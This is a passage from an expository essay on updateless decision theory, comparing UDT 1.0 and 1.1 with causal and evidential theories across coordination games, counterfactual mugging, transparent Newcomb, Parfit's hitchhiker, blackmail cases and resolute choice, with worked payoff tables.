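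Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 also has a reason of sorts for answering A, since its rule favours the earlier letter. This is a case-by-case reason, meaning one that favours an action at a single decision point considered alone. We might also call it locally arbitrary (a description, not an established term), because the order of the letters has no bearing on how good the whole policy is. In Dai's game, answering A has merit only because it can be half of AB, and the rule that led copy 1 to A does nothing to make copy 2 answer B.

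Predicting how the other copy will break its tie helps only if just one copy does it. If copy 2 predicts copy 1's choice, it sees that B is better and no longer faces a tie. But copy 1 can reason about copy 2 in the same way, and if both do so, both answer B. The copies would need a shared policy to settle which one makes the prediction.

A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post about using UDT in games, suggested roughly that UDT 1.1 is UDT 1.0 with a good tie-breaking rule. The post's author replied that every decision theory needs a way to break ties, and offered a variant of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the winning combinations. This makes the best policy unique, but the author holds that UDT 1.0 still cannot find it, because copy 1 has no obvious way to prove that its answer leads to any particular payoff.

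The variant succeeds as an argument only if the agent has to rely on proofs. Suppose AB pays each copy $10 and BA pays each copy $6. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to answer A or B, the expected total payoff is $10 for answering A and $6 for answering B, so it answers A. Copy 2, with the same even odds about copy 1, answers B, and they win $20 in total. But if copy 1 thought copy 2 had less than a 3/8 chance of answering B, it would answer B itself. UDT 1.1 doesn't depend on these odds, because it compares the two responses together.

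### Local and global optima

The coordination problem also arises for a single agent that receives only one of two possible observations. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows an agent the result, and asks it to name either $10 or $20. The experimenter also works out what the agent would have named after the other result. If the two answers match, the agent gets the amount it named. Otherwise it gets nothing.

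| Named after heads | Named after tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

A UDT 1.1 agent names $20 after either result. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to estimate the probability q that it would name $20 after tails. If it treats that answer as fixed, naming $20 now is worth 20q and naming $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it names $10 whenever q is below 1/3. An agent that is this pessimistic after both results always names $10, which makes its pessimism correct. An intuition that assigned probability 1 to naming $10 after the other result would also satisfy all the conditions in the defence of UDT 1.0 above, so those conditions do not guarantee a good result outside Dai's game.

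In game theory, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. We can treat each response in a policy as a separate player and give all the players the same goal of maximizing the whole policy's expected utility. Always naming $10 is then a Nash equilibrium, because changing either answer alone reduces the payoff from $10 to nothing. Changing both answers would raise the payoff to $20. The pessimistic agent has reached a local optimum, a policy that no single change improves, but has missed the global optimum, the best possible policy.

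A globally optimal policy is always locally optimal too, because if changing one response would improve a policy, that policy was not the best. But a locally optimal policy may not be globally optimal, as in the coin game. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows a similar result for agents that respond only to what they currently observe. For these agents, a policy is locally optimal roughly when it is consistent with CDT and with the probabilities given by the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for working out how likely one is to be at each place in a problem. Every globally optimal policy meets this condition, but a policy can meet it without being globally optimal.

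*the absent minded variations* explains why the local condition resembles a Nash equilibrium. Every action the policy might select must have the highest expected utility available, but that expected utility depends on the policy. An agent can therefore find nothing wrong with any of its actions and still be following a poor policy, because it checks each action assuming the rest of the policy stays the same.

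Dai's copies go wrong in another way. AA is not a Nash equilibrium, since either copy could secure the $20 if it alone changed its letter. Each copy chooses the wrong letter because it cannot tell what the other will do. If both choose by tossing fair coins, they reach an equilibrium, but a poor one. Their winnings average $10, and neither copy can change that by itself.

These cases also bear on Schwarz's thesis of Dynamic Consistency. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he explains that one half of the thesis requires people to believe that their individual choices together amount to an optimal strategy. The pessimistic agent in the coin game can defend each answer, given what it expects the other answer to be, but it could not defend choosing the pair. The game isn't a direct counterexample, because Schwarz's thesis concerns sequences of acts. But it does show that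 defending each choice given fixed expectations about the rest is a weaker test than defending the whole strategy.

### The two button games

In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, the author and a commenter argue about what UDT 1.1 adds. The author offers two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with a button 1 and a button 2.

In the matching game, both players win $100 if they both press button 1, $200 if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has a good equilibrium and a worse one, but the author thinks UDT 1.0 can solve it.

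In the instruction game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The author says this game has only one equilibrium but requires UDT 1.1.

These verdicts follow from the proof-based version of the theory. On receiving an observation, a UDT 1.0 player looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, the utility is such and such". In the matching game, Alice and Bob observe the same thing, so a player can prove that pressing button 2 yields $200. In the instruction game, a player who hears "press button 1" cannot prove that obeying yields $500, because the other player may have heard "press button 2", and the statement does not cover that player's response. A UDT 1.1 player looks for statements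 about whole mappings from observations to actions, so it can prove that the mapping "do as you are told" yields $500. The author concludes that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but is not meant to choose among them.

The commenter doubts both verdicts. In the instruction game, it seems better to obey unless obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. The arithmetic supports the commenter even more strongly than that. Let r be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and s the probability that the other obeys if this one does not. Obeying is worth

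500r + 100(1 − r) = 100 + 400r

and disobeying is worth 100s. Since no probability exceeds 1, disobeying can never be worth more than $100, and obeying can never be worth less. Even a negative correlation produces at worst a tie, when r is 0 and s is 1. So a UDT 1.0 agent that works with probabilities, as Dai's does, has no real difficulty with the instruction game. Dai's two letters are a better test, because there neither answer is safe.

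The commenter accepts that UDT 1.0 may well press button 2 in the matching game, but thinks it succeeds only by assuming the right correlation between Alice and Bob. If Alice treated Bob's choice as independent and gave him less than a 1/3 chance of pressing button 2, she would press button 1. The author can reply that Alice and Bob have the same input, so one response determines both their actions. But in Dai's theory an input contains all of an agent's memories and sensory data, and two people in different rooms are very unlikely to have exactly the same ones. If the inputs differ even in an irrelevant detail, UDT 1.0 has to assume that the responses are correlated, whereas UDT 1.1 can choose both responses at once.

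The two do not fully settle their disagreement. The author concedes that the difference between the versions may become less clear once probabilities replace proofs, and says that we would need a formal account of mathematical intuition to know which problems UDT 1.0 can solve.

### Agents that do not share an algorithm

UDT 1.1 solves Dai's game for two copies because both compute the same policy. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* tries to do without that assumption. It notes that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, then "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them all the highest possible expected utility. A player could therefore adopt UDT without first proving anything about the other players' minds. The others would only need to be rational enough, and they would have no motive to cheat. The proposal doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players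 there value the same outcome differently.

One reader objected that following UDT may not be the best reply if the other players have already settled on something else. The author agreed that a player is at most "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, and admitted being very unsure about the idea. Dai's game shows how the assumption can fail even among players who all choose optimal policies. If copy 1 follows AB and a stranger in the place of copy 2 follows BA, both answer A and win nothing. To succeed, they need a common tie-breaking rule as well as common values. The author's suggestion that players follow the simplest of the best equilibria does not break the tie, because AB and BA are equally simple.

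The lack of a common rule becomes a bigger problem if the players' preferences differ. Suppose AB gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 5, BA gives them 5 and 4, and matching letters give them nothing. Both players prefer either winning combination to failure, but they no longer share a ranking of policies, and any rule for choosing between AB and BA favours one player. Even two copies with the same values might fail to coordinate if one had much less time to compute than the other and had to settle for a different policy.

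*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than missing details. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag makes sense only for a hunter who trusts the other to do the same. The post says that UDT 1.1 ensures an agent "can hunt stag with itself", but doesn't ensure that separate agents can hunt stag together. An updateless agent fixes its strategy before looking at the evidence, including what it has learned about the other players from experience. The post compares this to people who must write their decisions on slips of paper simultaneously, without peeking.

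Fixing a strategy first can be an advantage against an updateful opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If an updateful driver knows that the other has committed to driving straight, it does best to swerve. Two updateless drivers may both try to commit first, which the post calls a race to make the most uninformed decision. The post's author suspects that agents can reach a good equilibrium only by learning about each other, as players do when they repeat a game. But repeated games have a great many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone, according to a set of results known as the folk theorem.

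The post's author still thinks it wise to be updateless about ordinary empirical facts, and the objection does not apply to a single agent coordinating with itself. All instances of one agent share a prior, so they can work out the same policy from it. Separate agents usually have similar beliefs only because they have learned from the same world, so an agent that sets aside what it has learned loses its reason to expect the others to choose as it does.

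## Problems with a predictor

Dai's two copies lose nothing by following a common policy, since each is happy with the letter it chose. When a predictor is involved, the best policy can require an agent to accept a loss that it could easily avoid. This happens when the agent's payoff depends on what it would do after an observation that it never makes. *Updateless decision theories*, a short Arbital wiki entry, uses this dependence to distinguish updateful from updateless theories. We can expect an updateful theory to do well if the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to the inputs it actually receives, and an updateless theory to do well even if the payoff also depends on how the agent would respond to inputs it never receives.

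### Counterfactual mugging

After tails, Nesov's predictor asks for $100, and after heads it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. With a fair coin and a predictor that is always right, the two policies have these values under the prior:

- Paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

But the agent has to choose after the coin has landed tails. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out the easy justifications for paying at that point. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it has made no promise. It will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so the agent can't suppose that another version of itself is collecting the prize.

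A causal reasoner refuses to pay because paying causes only the loss of $100. An evidential reasoner refuses too, because the $10,000 can be won only on heads, which it ruled out when it updated on tails. EDT counts correlations, and under the prior, being willing to pay correlates strongly with winning, but that correlation disappears after the update.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EDT: expected utility given tails and the action | −$100 | $0 |
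| UDT: expected utility given the response to tails | $4,950 | $0 |

The theories diverge when EDT conditions on tails. Ranking policies instead of actions after that step would not make them agree, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* remarks that it is hard to construct any reasonable problem in which ranking policies at that point would make a difference.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the same three verdicts, and adds that CDT seems to recommend paying if the agent will face the game again, because paying now would improve its chances in the next round. A causal reasoner would also pay if it had already signed a contract like the one Nesov describes, made with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it keeps the $100. Paying is then cheaper after tails, and before the toss a causal reasoner would pay up to $4,950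 for the contract. CDT and UDT therefore agree that the agent should arrange beforehand to pay, but they disagree about whether it should pay if it had no chance to arrange this.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right with probability a about both payers and refusers, paying is worth $5,000a − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a exceeds 50.5 per cent. With a perfect predictor, an updateless agent would hand over any sum below $10,000 after tails. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a more extreme case, in which a predictor asks for 15 murders because the coin didn't land the way that would have brought humanity some enormous benefit. One reply was that anyone who hears such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met a real predictor. That is a good reason to doubt the set-up, but it doesn't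 help an agent that has no such doubts.

Another commenter invented a predictor called "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega instead of Nesov's predictor. Paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. (A commenter got 9/29, or 31 per cent, by mistakenly using $1,000 instead of $100 for the payment.) Nesov answered that the agent should commit to paying in exactly the situation he described. Someone else pointed out that Nesov's predictor certainly exists once it has appeared, while No-mega is still a remote possibility.

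An updateless agent can't give this last reply, because it depends on updating. The agent must have believed from the start that predictors who reward payers were more likely than predictors who reward refusers, or at least that they offered more. One commenter defended UDT this way, arguing that the prior should give much more weight to meeting Nesov's predictor than to meeting it while No-mega watches.

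### A reason that depends on the coin

After tails, the agent can reason that paying would cost $100 and bring in nothing. This case-by-case reason for refusing is locally arbitrary, though in a different way from the tie-break in Dai's game, where Copy 1 answered A because of alphabetical order. Here the reason depends only on how the coin landed. Had it landed heads, the same agent with the same values would have received $10,000 only if it was willing to pay after tails. The prior gives both sides equal weight, whichever one comes up.

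The comparison with alphabetical order is not entirely fair to the refuser. Nobody's interests depend on the order of the letters, whereas the coin's result determines whether the agent is about to lose $100. A causal or evidential theorist will say that nothing could be more relevant, and that ignoring the result throws away information. The refuser's reason is arbitrary only by the standard of the prior, and the two sides disagree about whether that is the right standard.

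One of Nesov's readers argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. In that case, the predictor tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but its simulation of you refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the coin lands tails. A second reader objected that the coin has already landed, so the two scenarios are no longer equally likely, and paying cannot get you the $10,000. Both readers describe the situation correctly, but they disagree about whether to judge a response by its result on one side of the coin or on both.

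A symmetrical version of the game makes the case for refusing look weaker. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. A causal reasoner refuses after either result, because its payment can't affect the prize. It saves $100 but wins nothing, while an agent with a policy of paying makes $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

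An evidential reasoner might pay in the symmetrical game, if it treats its response to heads as evidence of how it would have responded to tails. Nesov's game asks for a response only after tails, so it provides no such evidence. The refuser also has a stronger case in Nesov's game because a payer who sees tails loses $100 for good, whereas a payer in the symmetrical game never loses money overall.

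### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gary Drescher. The details of the predictor's rule matter here, so it helps to fix one version. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. It takes no interest in what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, the four policies have these values:

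| Large box full | Large box empty | Calculation | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | take the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the small box | leave the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| take both | take the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

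The best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is full and take it when the large one is empty. Leaving $1,000 beside an empty box achieves nothing, because it doesn't affect the prediction. An agent following any of the three theories therefore takes the small box in that case.

The theories disagree about the full box because CDT and EDT first update on seeing the million. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent that skips this step. When it sees the full box, it asks what would follow if its decision procedure returned "take both" in response to a full box, and concludes that the box would probably have been empty. The agent thus judges an option by a situation that conflicts with what it sees, which may be why most people, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, think it is rational to take both.

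Published accounts sometimes mix two versions of the problem. An account may define the predictor's rule by the agent's response to a full box, and then report that an updateless agent leaves the small box even when the large one is empty. That conclusion holds in a different version, where the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the small box on seeing the large one *empty*. The best policy in that version is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990. Under the original rule, this policy is the worst of the four and appears in the bottom row of the table.

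An agent that follows EDT would also pay not to look into the boxes. Suppose it can put on a blindfold. The predictor foresees whether it will, and fills the large box for a blindfolded agent if it expects that agent to leave the small one. With the blindfold on, the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, so it leaves the small box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, it will take both boxes if it sees the million, and it can work this out beforehand, so it expects $11,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, even though the boxes would show it nothing false, because it knows that the way it would respond to a full box makes a full box unlikely.

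A causal reasoner would not buy the blindfold, since it takes both boxes with or without it. An updateless agent expects $990,000 if it is blindfolded and $990,010 if it can see. It would pay up to $10 to look, because looking lets it take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the predictor has wrongly left the large box empty.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that comes from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city in return for $1,000, which the agent can withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver has no means of enforcing the deal, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent is lying about its intention to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of dying at $1,000,000. The policies for what to do on reaching the city are then worth:

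- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Not paying: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Once in the city, a causal reasoner has nothing more to gain from the driver and keeps the $1,000. An evidential reasoner also refuses to pay, because it has already updated on its safe arrival and paying would indicate only that it will have less money. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An updateless agent pays, because under the prior its response in the city affects its chance of getting there.

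Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is equivalent to the transparent boxes, and the payoffs match if we add $1,001,000 to every outcome. A hitchhiker in the city then has $1,000,000 after paying or $1,001,000 after not paying, and one left in the desert has $1,000. These are the payoffs of the transparent boxes for an agent that takes the small box when the large one is empty. The better policy beats the worse one by $979,010 in both problems.

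Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the descriptions make different things vivid, namely the money left behind in the small box in one story and death in the desert in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should not trust such intuitions much.

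That conclusion weakens a popular argument for UDT as well as one against it. If people want to pay the driver out of gratitude or because they made a promise, their reaction is not evidence that they accept choosing by the prior. And a firm causal theorist who accepts the equivalence may instead decide that the hitchhiker is rational to keep the money.

### Blackmail

An agent's policy can affect whether anyone has a reason to threaten it. Soares and Fallenstein give two examples, both about an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market and an honest researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly from its source code.

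In *evidential blackmail*, an agent has heard rumours about the head of a company it invests in, and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money.

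An evidential reasoner that receives the message works out that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal that either exists already or doesn't. An updateless agent looks at how the policies do under the prior, where the chance of a scandal is 0.4 per cent whatever it would do about the message:

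- Paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million lost
- Refusing: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million lost

An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always, while an agent that would refuse receives it only when there is a scandal. UDT therefore refuses, even in the form that counts every correlation between a policy and its results. Paying correlates with escaping the scandal only after the agent conditions on having received the message, so EDT goes wrong here only because it updates.

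*Functional Decision Theory* retells the case with termites and calls it "XOR blackmail", after the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. An infestation would cost $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to answer evidential theorists who say that enough self-knowledge would protect an agent in the smoking lesion problem. An evidential reasoner who knows exactly how it will decide still pays here, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter rather than from a hidden cause of the agent's choice.

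*Counterfactual blackmail* is a problem for CDT. A researcher has written a virus that would crash the markets and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can prevent the crash by wiring the researcher $100 million during that day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

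Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million or more. An evidential reasoner that conditions on the release also pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the threat, so under the prior, refusing loses nothing and paying loses $100 million.

Suppose there is a probability e that the researcher, by mistake or out of stubbornness, releases the virus on an agent that would refuse. If we take the lower figure for the damage, refusing then costs $150 million × e on average, which is less than $100 million as long as e is below two-thirds. Refusing can therefore be the better policy even if such errors are common, but when one occurs, the agent knowingly loses an extra $50 million by refusing. Critics of UDT base an objection called Bomb on a rare error of this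 sort.

Updatelessness doesn't protect a causal reasoner from every threat, either. In Soares and Fallenstein's *retro blackmail* variation, the researcher has obtained the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The agent would benefit from rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher could predict this from the old code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent sees no causal link between its choice now and the behaviour of the copy the researcher is studying. If it is certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it will even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed.

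Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless variant of CDT, which handles counterfactual blackmail correctly, still pays in the retro version. The prediction comes from a copy of the agent's code that existed before the agent chose its policy, so the policy cannot cause the prediction. To refuse, the agent must also take into account the logical link between itself and the copy.

The table below lists the verdicts on all these problems except the retro version. The last two columns give the values, under the prior, of UDT's policy and of the policy that responds differently to the observation in the first column.

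| Problem and observation | CDT | EDT | UDT | UDT's policy | Other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay | $4,950 | $0 |
| Transparent boxes, large box full | take both | take both | leave the small box | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | don't pay | don't pay | pay | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| Evidential blackmail, message received | refuse | pay | refuse | −$0.6 million | −$100.2 million |
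| Counterfactual blackmail, virus released | pay | pay | refuse | $0 | −$100 million |

### An opponent who draws inferences

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure as these problems that needs only an opponent who can reason about the other player. This makes it harder to dismiss as fantasy than the versions with perfect predictors or lie-detecting drivers.

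Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may reveal it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he really believes. They play once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

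Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she reveals it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she conceals it, she loses p², where p is the probability Bob then states. After updating on the low card, a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner will therefore both reveal it.

But a player who reveals low cards gives herself away when she draws a high one. Bob hears nothing from her, concludes that the card is high and says 1, and she loses a dollar. If Bob understands her policy, Alice's losses in dollars are as follows:

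| Low card | High card | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reveal | reveal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| reveal | conceal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| conceal | reveal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| conceal | conceal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always concealing is the only policy that tells Bob nothing. He then says 1/2 each time, and Alice loses 25 cents. The other three all let him identify the card, and they cost her 50 cents on average. The reason lies in the squares. Under every policy that Bob understands, his stated probability averages 1/2 over the two cards, and

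average of p² = (1/2)² + variance of p

so whatever Alice's behaviour tells him increases the variance, and with it her average loss. An updateless Alice conceals her low card and accepts the 25 cents.

Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Drawing a low card corresponds to seeing tails. Concealing it costs Alice 25 cents, but it means she would have lost 75 cents less with a high card. These stakes are much closer together than Nesov's $100 and $10,000, but concealing still has the higher expected value under the prior.

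The game still involves prediction, because Bob's inference has to track what Alice would really do. If he judged her by a general theory of card players, regardless of her own policy, she could reveal a low card without making her silence about a high one more suspicious. He also has to predict her policy fairly accurately. Suppose he must guess whether Alice always conceals or reveals only her low cards, is right with probability a, and states his probability as though his guess were certain. Always concealing then costs her 1 − 0.75a dollars on average, because whenever he misreads her he takes her silence as proof of a high card. Revealing only low cards costs her 0.125 + 0.375a dollars. Concealing is better only if a is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent, whereas the predictor in counterfactual mugging has to be right just 50.5 per cent of the time.

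## Plans made early and choices made later

An agent can also fall short of its best policy when nobody is predicting its behavior, because it has to carry out the policy one choice at a time. Philosophers and economists had written about this problem for decades before Dai's post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when each choice in a series seems to serve her concerns well but the series as a whole serves them badly.

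### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes there. She first chooses whether to go and then, if she goes, what to order. Meacham gives no numbers, but these fit his story:

| Plan | Value judged at home | Value judged at the bar |
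|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | – |
| Go and order a soft drink | 10 | 4 |
| Go and order alcohol | 0 | 6 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it, and chooses again at the next step. For example, she goes to the bar planning to have a soft drink, finds she now prefers alcohol, and ends up with the outcome she had ranked last at the start.

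A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice and works backwards. She predicts that she would order alcohol at the bar, so going there is worth 0. Staying at home is worth 5, so she stays at home.

A resolute chooser goes to the bar and orders a soft drink because that was her plan. By the preferences she had at home, she does best of the three choosers, but only if she can stick to the plan. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that nobody can do this without some device that forces the later self to comply, but defenders of resolute choice disagree.

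In this example, a craving reverses the drinker's preferences. The passage of time can also reverse preferences, because people often come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small reward gets close. Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar decision tree, although his values never change. Arriving safely in the city is enough to make paying look pointless.

### Resolute choice compared with UDT

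The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in 1990. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sets it out in four steps:

1. List all the strategies that the decision tree allows.
2. Work out how likely each strategy makes each outcome.
3. Choose the best of these distributions by the preferences one has at the start.
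4. Follow the chosen strategy throughout the tree.

This is nearly the same as McAllister's procedure for UDT 1.1, but the motive was different. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina wanted to defend people who do not maximise expected utility, for instance because they value certainty for its own sake. Peter Hammond had shown in 1988 that an agent who keeps to its plans and ignores every branch of the tree it did not reach must essentially maximise expected utility. McClennen and Machina's agents still keep to their plans, but they take the unreached branches into account.

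In one of Wakker's examples, a person will face one of two choices, with equal probability. Each is between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. On a standard model of how people feel about risk, gambling in both cases has a value of 24.2, gambling in only one has a value of 23.9, and taking the $40 in both has a value of 25.7. Someone who assumes she would have gambled in the other case will gamble in this one too, and so miss the best strategy, which is to take the $40 in both. A pessimistic agent in the coin game makes the same mistake when it names $10 after either result. Wakker recommends judging each option together with the best response in the other case, whereas earlier authors had held that response fixed.

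An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this trap unless something in the environment, such as a predictor, links the two branches. For McClennen's agent, its attitude to risk alone can link them.

A more important difference is whether the agent must have made an earlier decision. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather let a coin decide than pick a child herself. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin argues that since she prefers tossing a coin to choosing Abigail outright, she should toss again. She gives Abigail the treat anyway, because she had decided to do so if the coin landed heads.

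McClennen's agent has usually made such a decision. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper explains that McClennen's justification appeals to both the earlier and the later self. Both gain from coordinating over time, and both can see that they would lose something by breaking the resolve. But she also quotes a note in which McClennen allows that an agent that never made a resolve could still count as relevant what it would have resolved if it had considered the matter.

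With that addition, resolute choice comes very close to UDT. But McClennen did not want to detach it from its practical benefits. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. Its present self gains nothing by coordinating with an earlier one, so McClennen's justification doesn't seem to cover paying the $100. Piper argues that resolute choice holds even without the benefits, as what Kant would call a law of rationality.

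David Gauthier defends keeping to a plan by appealing to the disposition behind it. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a 1986 passage in which Gauthier says that a disposition for making decisions is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. This criterion favours much the same behaviour as UDT, but it tests dispositions that people hold, whereas UDT can work out the best policy at the time of the decision.

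Greene likens such theories to an experiment that varies the agent's decision theory instead of its act. In Newcomb's problem, varying the act favours two-boxing and varying the theory favours one-boxing. On this account, two-boxers and one-boxers are running different experiments, and neither side is wrong about the results.

### Satan's apple

The drinker gets into trouble because her preferences change. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) describes a case in which the agent's values stay the same and there is no predictor.

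Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and losing the Garden is worth −10.

Consider any single piece. If Eve is going to take only finitely many of the others, this one gives her more apple at no cost. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden whatever she does about this piece, so she might as well have it. Taking it is better either way. But the same reasoning applies to every piece, and the totals are:

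- taking none: 0
- taking the first k pieces: 1 − 1/2^k
- taking all of them: 1 − 10 = −9

The case resembles a puzzle by Warren Quinn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he keeps going and ends in agony. He prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers the lowest to the highest, so his preferences form a loop. Many philosophers would blame the loop. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect of this kind, yet *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that the agents in its examples, including Eve, are just as open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money.

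Arntzenius and colleagues think the argument for taking every piece fails if Eve has to choose her complete set of pieces at once. The best overall choice among finitely many options always includes the better option on each separate question, but there may be no best overall choice when there are infinitely many. Here, every finite set of pieces is worse than some larger one. Eve should take a large finite number, but no theory can determine exactly how many.

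If she has to choose piece by piece, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice affects the later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her choices don't influence one another, CDT requires her to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help if she remains free to drop it, because the next piece will be worth having too.

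Eve fails because she chooses each response separately, as Dai's two copies do. Updating doesn't cause her failure, since all she learns along the way is what she has taken. UDT 1.1 would compare whole sets of pieces, but its instruction is to pick the policy with the highest total, and no policy here has one. It would need a rule for settling on a policy that is good enough.

### Blaming the lack of binding

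Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to lose the Garden in the version where her choices don't influence one another. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 wants the best for Eve and can't affect what the others say, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others should reason the same way. An evidential theorist might object that if the advisors are alike, one advisor's refusal is a sign that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject this objection.

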